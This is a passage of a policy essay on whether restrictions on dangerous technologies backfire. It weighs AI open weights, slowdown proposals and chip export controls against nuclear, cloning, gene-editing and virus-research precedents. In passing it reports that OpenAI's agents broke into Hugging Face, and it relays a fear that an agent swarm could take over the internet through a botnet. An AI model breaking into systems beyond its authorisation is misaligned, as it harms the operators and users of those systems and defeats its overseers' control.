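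However, scarcity explains less than it seems to. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic one without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' interview *3 Questions*, Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s and says that most of the capable countries, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building a bomb. He attributes their restraint to economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without nuclear weapons.

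If Kemp is right, technical control was strongest when the weapons were new, and politics was the main limit on their spread afterwards. Scarcity may plausibly have given governments some decades to build the alliances, the treaty and the taboo, much as Toner hopes to use the lag in AI. Kemp does not claim this, and the ties might have restrained those countries even if uranium had been easy to enrich from the start. He does allow that technical barriers still hinder badly organised states, such as Libya.

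Kemp's history also complicates Toner's contrast between nuclear weapons and AI. She argues that nuclear control lasted because the technology never advanced to the point where a bomb needed only a trace of uranium, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year. The amount of uranium needed stayed roughly constant, but by Kemp's account the skill and tools needed to enrich it became ordinary, and the number of nuclear powers still grew slowly. So a capability can become easy to acquire without everyone acquiring it, if those able to acquire it have reasons not to.

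Those reasons apply to governments, which have alliances and trade to lose. They might also hold back the few companies that can train frontier models, so the nuclear record is fairly encouraging for agreements about training. It is much less encouraging about free models that thousands of people have, since a terrorist or a criminal has no alliances to lose. Even among states, Kemp names North Korea, which has few ties to other countries, as one of the difficult cases, and it did build nuclear weapons.

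## When a restriction makes things worse

A rule that restricts only some people still reduces harm as long as the others carry on much as before. Critics of restriction often reply that the others won't, because the rule itself will push work, customers or power towards somebody more dangerous. This is the backfire claim, which Hirschman called the perversity thesis. In the debate about AI it takes five forms, which need different evidence.

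| Form of the claim | What critics expect | What it changes in the sum below |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Development moves to less careful companies or to rival states | L, and also k if the new developers are worse |
| Disarmed defenders | Honest users obey and lose tools that criminals keep | Adds the harm those tools would have prevented |
| Concentration | A few firms gain power over everyone else | Adds a different harm, partly political |
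| Going underground | Work continues where nobody can inspect it | Raises k and makes L hard to measure |
| Forced self-reliance | A rival denied chips learns to do without them | L, which grows over the years |

### A test for backfire

By the leakage formula, a restriction increases harm only if the share of the stopped activity that moves elsewhere (L) times its relative danger there (k) is above 1. Suppose the activity becomes twice as dangerous when it moves. If 30% of it moves, the harm from that activity still falls by 40%. If 60% moves, the harm rises by 20%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

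| Relative danger (k) | Change in harm if 30% moves | Change in harm if 60% moves | Leakage above which harm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70% | −40% | 100% |
| 2 | −40% | +20% | 50% |
| 4 | +20% | +140% | 25% |

A restriction can make things worse by pushing AI development abroad, but only if development is more dangerous there or foreign developers end up doing more of it than the restriction stopped.

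In one respect they probably are. Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models, which nobody can then withdraw, whereas Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 within a day of the government's order. The American labs look less good on accidents, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. So k is probably above 1 for misuse by outsiders and uncertain for accidents during development.

Secrecy could raise k as well, because nobody outside a hidden project can check its safeguards. But a hidden project has trouble buying chips and hiring researchers, which should reduce L. Projects that stay hidden leave no record, so a small number of known cases would be weak evidence that little work had moved into secret.

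The calculation needs a separate term for lost defences. Suppose k is 2 and 30% of the activity moves, so the rule appears to cut harm by 40%. If defenders also lose tools that would have prevented half as much harm as the activity caused before the rule, total harm rises by 10%, even though the rule passes the leakage test.

### The open-weights letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, makes several of these arguments. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatory companies, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. He reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limit on open-weight models.

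The signatories argue that a ban would make things worse, not that restriction is futile. They concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that premature limits could "drive innovation overseas".

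Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack supports the argument about defenders. But Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse, and a closed developer could supply one to vetted defenders if the vetting were fast enough. The signatories also assume that attackers already use advanced AI. If no attacker yet has a particular capability, publishing it gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and maintainers' slow repairs after the Mythos Preview scans suggest that attackers might use it first.

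The concentration of AI in a few companies is harder to weigh, because it is partly a question of who should hold power. If American law stopped companies from publishing the weights of strong models, some of their customers would have to buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which could raise prices or refuse service. Supporters of restriction have to count this dependence as a drawback even if it makes nobody less safe.

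The safety version of the argument depends on an extra assumption. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of a serious breach, and the damage is proportional to its share of users. With 20 equal providers, the chance of at least one breach is 64%, and each breach affects a twentieth of users. With two, the chance is about 10%, and each breach affects half of them. The expected damage is the same. Concentration raises it only if damage grows faster than the number of users affected, or if competition makes providers more careful. Both are plausible, and the signatories argue for something like the second when they say many outside researchers can examine an open model and find its flaws.

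The overseas argument bears most directly on L, but the signatories don't estimate how much work would move overseas. An American ban on publishing weights would not bind Moonshot, and businesses that wanted to run their own models would have a strong reason to choose Chinese ones. In Raschka's December comparison, the best open model was already Chinese, twelve weeks ahead of the best American one.

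Many of the letter's signatories would also gain from the policy they recommend. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for firms like NVIDIA, and that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, according to Willison, it stated that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The signatories defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. The two sides were therefore closer on whether to ban open weights than the timing of their statements suggests.

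### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Fortune (2026), including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to an early count reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google.

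The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing progress, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wanted the government involved because, in their view, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises this as a claim that nobody can slow down alone, which is stronger than what the employees signed. OpenAI had in fact paused some of its training that summer.

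Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the competition between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. If the comparison is right, appeals to conscience will achieve little compared with an agreement that lets each company check that the others are complying. The comparison fails if a company would rather slow down even when its rival doesn't, for example because an accident would ruin it.

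On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must now slow the improvement of their models, though not stop training them. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do with more ability. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

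Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pauses made little sense in 2023 because early models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

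Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Donald Trump did not support him. He called the companies' concerns a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that Jensen Huang of NVIDIA wanted American companies to go "as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else" but never to ship unsafe products. A few weeks earlier, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026), he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two positions are compatible if Huang thinks no laboratory is out of control.

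David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar until May 2026 and still advises him, gave the most developed reply. In a 13 September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their two companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. He added that they already have a commercial reason to slow down, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

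Sacks also opposes a general pause. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he says of China in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The two positions are consistent if he thinks the leaders can stay ahead of China if they slow down for a while, but not if they stop. Otherwise they seem contradictory, since a duopoly with a widening lead should have little to fear from China.

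### How long a leader can slow down alone

Sacks says it is "pretty clear" that Chinese developers will not stop. If so, the work they would have done anyway is not leakage, because the American pause did not cause it. He fears that they would take the lead, which could happen even if no researchers or chips moved abroad.

A leader that slows down alone can delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability by no more than its lead. Suppose American companies would reach the capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese companies are four months behind. If the Americans halve their speed, they will take 24 months, but the Chinese will still take 16 if they keep up their pace. The capability will then appear only four months later than it would have, and in China first.

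The calculation assumes that the followers would keep advancing without the leaders. If they depended on the leaders so heavily that they always stayed four months behind, the American slowdown would delay the capability by the full 12 months. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between. Each month added to the lead, for instance by limiting the followers' access to chips or their use of distillation, adds a month to the delay that a leader can achieve alone.

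mtslive, in *America First*, takes the optimistic view that the United States could perhaps pace AI by itself, because it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. That holds only until someone else can. On the measured lags of three to eight months, Amodei's extra year or two would need either Chinese cooperation or followers who slow down a great deal when the leaders do.

### Regulatory capture

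Sacks has also complained for more than a year about regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that favours him, he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed body for testing models before release, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the American offices known for their queues. He expected its delays to slow the whole industry and let China win.

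This argument combines two claims about how restrictions backfire, that they concentrate the industry at home and that they push development abroad. It is strongest against rules that every developer must obey, because a fixed cost for testing and paperwork weighs more on a small company than on Anthropic. It is weaker against limits that apply only at the frontier, since Sacks himself counts just two companies there. He also objected that Amodei wanted evaluators to police companies outside the frontier, and that the evaluator METR is too closely tied to Anthropic to be independent.

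Trump made the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule might ruin small companies while protecting large ones, but it cannot both ruin Anthropic and entrench it.

Some people who don't oppose regulation are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He concludes that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Karpf rejects the genie objection outright, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks regulation changes what companies find profitable to build.

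The other side has interests too. A slowdown might leave Huang with unsold chips, and Sacks has invested in SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through its Grok models. People in the industry have also promoted the fear of losing to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI War". These interests are a reason to check each claim, but they don't show which claims are false.

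### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

American controls on chip exports, in force since October 2022, are the obvious place to look for forced self-reliance. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts total American computing power at ten times China's and growing. The controls can't explain all of that difference, because American companies also spend more. Astral Codex Ten describes them spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Brookings puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at just over $53 billion in three years. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Chan says that Chinese laboratories, especially startups, are short of computing power because of both the controls and limited capital.

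People who think the controls backfired say that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. Their usual example is DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a chip that NVIDIA had slowed down to comply with the first American limits. Five months earlier, Meta had used about 31 million hours on the faster H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's engineers adapted by writing special software to get around the H800's slower connections.

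However, much of DeepSeek's saving came from using only a small part of V3's weights for each word, a design that researchers had published years before and that Meta could also have chosen. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could copy them.

What a developer can train depends roughly on its supply of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If controls cut a rival's chips to a tenth of what it would have had, they leave it better off only if scarcity makes it more than ten times as efficient as it would otherwise have become. If they cut its chips by half, scarcity must more than double its efficiency. Efficiency gains copied from others don't count, since the rival could have copied them without the controls. The threshold would be much lower if the controls had removed only a small part of the supply, which may be the case where smuggling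 and licensed sales are large.

Graylin and Rosenwasser read the small gap between Chinese and American models as proof that export controls failed. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, fears that Chinese developers will be competitive near the frontier in 2028 if Washington loosens them. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* quotes the company's explanation that Chinese laboratories stayed close by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals fell behind, but its explanation, unlike Graylin and Rosenwasser's, predicts that the gap would widen if governments closed the loopholes. Washington instead loosened the controls by allowing H200 sales.

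The size of the gap cannot settle whether the restriction backfired, but testimony from the people affected helps somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had reason to say so, since he wanted to buy the chips, but his statement is still some evidence against the idea that the ban was helping him.

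The longer-term version of the claim, that a country cut off from American chips will develop its own and so remove the chokepoint, is more persuasive. Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases is consistent with this. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls began, and its 2015 industrial plan, "Made in China 2025", included chips. The controls probably strengthened that policy. The most important figure, and the hardest to estimate, is how many years they took off China's timetable.

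Even if the controls do shorten the life of the chokepoint, keeping chips on sale to preserve it would mean that the United States could keep its power over Chinese AI only by never using it. A government has reason to use the chokepoint now if it expects the most dangerous years to come soon, and to wait if it expects them in the 2040s.

### Coordination as the answer to leakage

If activity leaks because a rule binds some developers and not others, binding more of them reduces L. Amodei and the employees ask for this. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also urged the leading laboratories to slow down together. In their joint letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

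*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts can agree to this without giving anything up, and their agreement leaves open whether a laboratory would stop while its rivals continued.

Agreements among competitors also raise legal problems, because competition law exists partly to stop companies from jointly limiting what they offer. Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting that law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not be agreeing to it among themselves.

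In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He is therefore making the backfire claim against a stricter rule than his own. He and Sacks agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but disagree about whether careful rules at home would cause one.

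An American law would not bind China. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, wrote that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China pull ahead.

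Beijing may be hard to persuade to accept that combination. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times* describing the proposed slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive policy towards China is disrupting progress towards a global framework for AI safety. If that is right, chip controls make the remedy for leakage harder to reach, an effect that the comparison of chips and efficiency leaves out.

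The Cold War offers a counterexample. For about four decades, the United States and its allies kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom, and in that time Washington and Moscow still agreed to limit nuclear tests and missiles. But each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, whereas a limit on the pace of AI would need inspectors inside data centres and laboratories. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use it to warn each other of accidents, but it would not limit the AI systems either of them trains.

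## Human cloning

Scientists, ethicists and fertility doctors made the genie argument about human cloning a quarter of a century ago, so their forecasts are old enough to check. In February 1997, the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from the udder cell of an adult ewe. Ian Wilmut's team removed the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, replaced it with the nucleus of the udder cell, started the egg dividing with a small electric jolt, and placed the embryo in another ewe. Dolly was in effect a much younger identical twin of the ewe that supplied the cell. In principle, the same steps would clone a person.

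### The forecasts

The genie metaphor appeared in the first news stories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Report Cloning Adult Mammal*, experts agreed that "the genie is irretrievably out of the bottle" and thought that virtually any competent scientist could repeat the work. Wilmut wanted laws against cloning people, but the ethicist Ronald Munson called the technology "not, in principle, policeable". Others predicted that a ban would only move the work elsewhere. They said this had happened when Britain and other countries banned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and researchers left for Singapore. That precedent is doubtful, since Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards produced the first IVF baby in Britain in 1978.

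Munson gave Seachrist (1997) a more careful forecast, saying that a well-equipped laboratory could clone a person and that some wealthy eccentric would probably want to, but that most people found the idea too distasteful for it to become common.

Grahame Bulfield, Roslin's director, also used the image. In The Irish Times' *Animal cloning is 'out of the bottle'*, he says that if Roslin had not cloned a sheep that year, somebody else would have done it the next, and that "nobody is going to stop it". He was talking about farm animals, and he was right. By 2002 researchers had cloned cattle, pigs, mice, goats, cats and rabbits. The published method was the same for animals and people, so the spread of knowledge cannot explain why researchers went on to clone animals but not people.

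Two books of the period predicted that people would be cloned. The publisher of *Remaking Eden*, by the Princeton biologist Silver, described human cloning as "in all probability, inevitable". Gregory Stock expected it to become about as controversial as heart surgery, according to MIT Technology Review's *Dolly at 10* (2007).

In *Cloning Can't Be Stopped* (MIT Technology Review, June 2002), the historian Daniel Kevles pointed out that moralists had condemned artificial insemination, IVF and surrogate motherhood, and that the public had come to accept all three once they served people who wanted children. By 2002 IVF had produced perhaps more than 500,000 babies, and polls already found 6 to 7% of American adults in favour of human cloning. Kevles expected research on cloned embryos for medicine to make the technique safer, after which demand would probably overcome the remaining moral objections.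 He thought the first clone would probably appear outside the United States, perhaps in China.

Kevles wrote that human cloning "will almost surely happen", but most of his argument depends on someone first making it safe for mother and child. He also gave no date, unlike the people who said they were about to clone someone, so his forecast could still come true.

The most prominent were Severino Antinori, an Italian gynaecologist, and Panos Zavos, who had just left the University of Kentucky. In January 2001 Antinori boasted that someone would clone a human within a year. At a conference in Rome that March, Zavos announced that "Dolly is here, and we are next", according to News On 6's *Italian doctor leads team looking to clone first human* (2001). He said that 600 to 700 couples wanted to take part and that he had unlimited private funding. By August, Buncombe reported, the two men planned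 to have more than 200 women carrying cloned embryos by the end of the year. In May 2002, after they had fallen out, Zavos told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he expected a cloned child the following year.

According to Progress Educational Trust's *More clone claims*, Zavos then argued that because cloning was inevitable, governments that worried about the risks should fund and regulate it. Rael, leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, had founded a company called Clonaid to clone people. He wanted no limits, and said in written testimony quoted by Beliefnet (2001) that "nothing should stop science".

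### The rules

Governments moved quickly by the standards of international law. In January 1998, eleven months after the news about Dolly, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed a UNESCO declaration that rejects reproductive cloning. Most countries still had no ban in the early 2000s. UNESCO's director-general counted 26 countries with bans in 2001, according to Inf'OGM, a French biotechnology newsletter, and Kevles counted 24 in 2002.

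The United States still has no comprehensive federal ban. Bill Clinton backed one in 1997 on the advice of his bioethics commission, and the House passed one on 31 July 2001 by 265 votes to 162 (Klotzko, *In Cloning, Will One Person Really Make a Difference?*). Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but the House bill also banned therapeutic cloning, in which researchers make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb. The bill stalled in the Senate because enough senators wanted that research to continue. A narrower bill might have passed, although opponents of all embryo research would have resisted it.

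The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) filled part of the gap by claiming authority over any attempt to clone a human. Testifying for the agency, Zoon (2001) told a House committee that the FDA would not permit human cloning at that time because of unresolved safety questions. The FDA also wrote to Clonaid that going ahead without the agency's permission would be illegal.

The same dispute over therapeutic cloning weakened the UN's later effort. Its non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning of March 2005 called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The rules against human cloning were therefore patchy, and anyone determined to evade them could go where they did not apply. Antinori said he would work in an unnamed Mediterranean country or on a ship in international waters,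 according to CORDIS's *Human cloning plan draws condemnation*.

### The claims of success

Clonaid announced on 27 December 2002 that the first human clone, a girl called Eve, had been born the day before. UPI's *Company claims to have cloned human* (2002) reports that the company offered no physical evidence but promised that independent scientists would compare samples from mother and child. Hitt's *Identifying Eve* reports that scientists were still doubtful a week later because nobody had yet cloned a primate by this method and Clonaid had published no paper or photograph.

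Clonaid eventually claimed to have cloned five babies. The Center for Public Integrity found that the company's only evidence was one photograph, which it gave to the Brazilian press in March 2003. According to Memorial University's *The Raelian Movement & "CLOANAID"*, Brigitte Boisselier, who ran the company, later admitted under legal questioning that she had never seen the supposed clones or tested their genes.

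Zavos's cloned child was not born in 2003 either. In 2009 he said he had placed cloned embryos in several women and none had become pregnant. Nobody confirmed this account. *Cloning for medicine* (Le Roux, 2016), an AFP review of the field twenty years after Dolly's birth, reported that neither the promised medical miracles nor the feared human copies had appeared. No independent scientist has verified the birth of a cloned human. A secret birth remains possible, but everyone who publicly claimed success had a strong motive to prove it, and none did, although a DNA test would have been enough.

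### Why nobody has done it

The simplest explanation for why people have not been cloned is that it was too difficult and dangerous. *Don't Clone Humans*, a 2001 article by Ian Wilmut and the MIT biologist Rudolf Jaenisch, warned that at best a few percent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth, that many of those animals died soon afterwards, and that there was no reason to expect better results in people. Jaenisch thought the defects in cloned animals came from a fundamental biological problem, which practice would not solve as it had solved problems with IVF. Colin Stewart of the National Cancer Institute had suggested in 1997 that cloning might not work in humans at all, because a human embryo starts using its own genes earlier than a sheep embryo does and so has less time to reset the donor's DNA.

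Experiments on monkeys weakened this explanation. In January 2018, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the first primates cloned by Dolly's method. (The cloned monkeys of 1997 came from embryo cells, which are much easier to clone from.) The team treated the eggs with substances that helped reset the donor DNA.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births | Survived |
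|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, from adult cells | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques, from fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques, from adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |

A rich and ruthless person could probably find 21 surrogate mothers. If people responded as the macaques did, the result would be about two healthy babies and many failed pregnancies. But those babies would be copies of a fetus, whereas Antinori's customers wanted copies of themselves or of a relative. That requires cells from someone already born, and both macaques cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. At that experiment's success rate, his 200 women would have had about ten babies, and he would have had to expect all or most of them to die. Technical difficulty therefore explains the lack of human clones well until 2018 but less well since then, especially the lack of clones made from fetal cells.

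Legal bans only partly explain why no human clone has appeared, because most countries had no ban in 2002 and no clone appeared in those countries either. Under the leakage argument, the work should have moved there. Antinori and Zavos did look abroad, but the biologists who were best at cloning animals did not go with them. Wilmut called human attempts "criminally irresponsible", according to Time. Don Wolf, who was trying to clone monkeys in Oregon, thought the idea was ridiculous, according to Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky*.

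Professional bodies also opposed human cloning. The president of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine gave Congress testimony titled *Safety Concerns Render any Attempt at Human Cloning Unethical* (Soules, 2001). Carl Feldbaum, head of the biotechnology industry's association, had called opposition to human cloning "a no-brainer" within days of the news about Dolly. Professional opposition matters more for cloning than it would for software, because cloning needs women willing to give eggs and carry embryos, doctors to treat them and embryologists with rare skills, and most of the professionals would lose their jobs or licences if the public found out. But it is hard to tell whether a norm against cloning held the professionals back or only its danger. They objected mainly because it was unsafe, and Kevles would say that they would have accepted it if it had become as safe as IVF.

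Demand for human cloning also turned out to be small. Even if Zavos told the truth about his 600 to 700 couples, they were far fewer than the hundreds of thousands who had already had children through IVF. Most infertile couples could use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and a clone would appeal mainly to those who rejected donors or wanted to replace someone who had died. Medical researchers also lost interest because other technologies largely replaced cloning in the search for replacement tissue, as Le Roux reports. Kevles had counted on research into cloning for replacement tissue to make cloning babies safer.

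None of these factors is a sufficient explanation by itself. Weak demand probably made the others more effective, since few people with the necessary skill had anything to gain by breaking the rules.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018, ten months after the news about the macaques, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists thought the method was far too new to use on people because it could cause unintended mutations that the children might pass on to their descendants.

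With embryo editing, someone did go ahead as soon as the technique allowed it. Editing was much easier than cloning, since He Jiankui only had to add one injection to ordinary IVF. By his account, he needed 11 embryos to achieve the twin pregnancy. He also kept the work secret until after the birth, although China's official guidelines forbade it. So a medical experiment that breaks the rules is not always hard to hide for the length of a pregnancy.

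The World Health Organization called such editing irresponsible, and many scientists demanded a moratorium, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) ("The age of à la carte babies is coming"). A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. China then amended its criminal law, with effect from March 2021, to make implanting an edited or cloned human embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. No other team has publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited child.

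Investors have nevertheless returned to the idea. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, raised about $30 million, with Sam Altman of OpenAI among its backers. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* ("Children to order"), a Slovenian report, repeats press accounts that Preventive considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results first. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics.

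In September, NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) described Origin's laboratory in New York, where scientists test editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. Congress forbids the FDA to consider experiments that would lead to an edited baby, and Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Companies that want paying patients and reputable doctors have reason to seek a change in the law before they act. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries where clinics would not need permission.

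Demand for embryo editing could be larger than it ever was for cloning. Tie cites hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases, but most couples at risk can already test IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, like the one for bowel cancer in a family that NPR interviewed, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it. With four embryos, the chance that all inherit it is about 6%. Editing would help couples who produce very few embryos, as that family did. Demand would be far greater if parents could choose height or intelligence, which critics suspect some investors want. Tie denies any such aim, and scientists do not yet know how to edit embryos for those traits.

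### From clones to models

Human cloning is a counterexample to the claim that whatever can be done will be done, or at least to the version that says it will be done by a certain time. The method was public, hundreds of couples had reportedly volunteered, and most of the world had no law against it. Even counting only from 2018, when the cloning of macaques showed that the method could work in primates, more than eight years have passed without a verified human clone. People who call a technology inevitable should therefore have to explain who will want it and who with the necessary skill will agree to supply it.

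Companies compete to build stronger AI models, and customers pay them tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas almost no competent laboratory wanted to clone a person. AI and cloning differ even more in how easily the results can be copied. Each cloned child would need new eggs, another surrogate mother and nine months, however many clones came before. The Dolly paper resembled a published training method, but cloning has no equivalent of released weights, which can be copied without repeating the training.

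He Jiankui's editing of human embryos is a more useful case for thinking about rules that one person breaks. If the harm from embryo editing grows with the number of edited children, the rules have worked well, because only three are known. If editing had instead given the first child a new disease that could spread to everyone else, the same rules would have failed completely.

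## Gain-of-function research on viruses

An altered virus, unlike a gene-edited child, could spread to other people. Virologists have argued since 2011 about experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily, and some have called limits on such work pointless.

The U.S. government (2014) defined "gain of function" as any modification of a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity, which covers much of ordinary biology. The dispute is about the small part of this research that might make a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, blames the ambiguous term for complicating American policy and debate for a decade. Researchers do these experiments to learn which changes to watch for in wild viruses and to get a start on vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that an altered virus will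 escape from a laboratory, or that someone will use the published results to make one on purpose.

### Two papers on bird flu

By early 2012, 577 people had confirmed cases of H5N1 bird flu and 340 of them had died, according to The Hindu's *Censorship won't stop bird flu contagion*. Nearly all had caught it from animals. In 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread this way between mammals.

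US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers before publication. The board, which could only advise, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the research, announced the recommendation on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

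Several people answered that withholding the details was futile. Fouchier wrote that his team had developed no new methods and had used only what anyone could find in the scientific literature. Daniel Perez, a flu researcher at the University of Maryland, thought that earlier studies made it "almost impossible to prevent access to details on the methodology". The blog emptywheel said it was "already too late", because a news article in November had described key parts of the work.

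They were right about some of the knowledge. Anyone could read about the general techniques, and the field had known that the result was possible since Fouchier's talk at a conference in Malta that September. Knowing that a result is possible helps an imitator, as OpenAI's first reasoning model helped its rivals. But the full results were still unpublished, and Fouchier declined to discuss the details in the article that emptywheel relied on.

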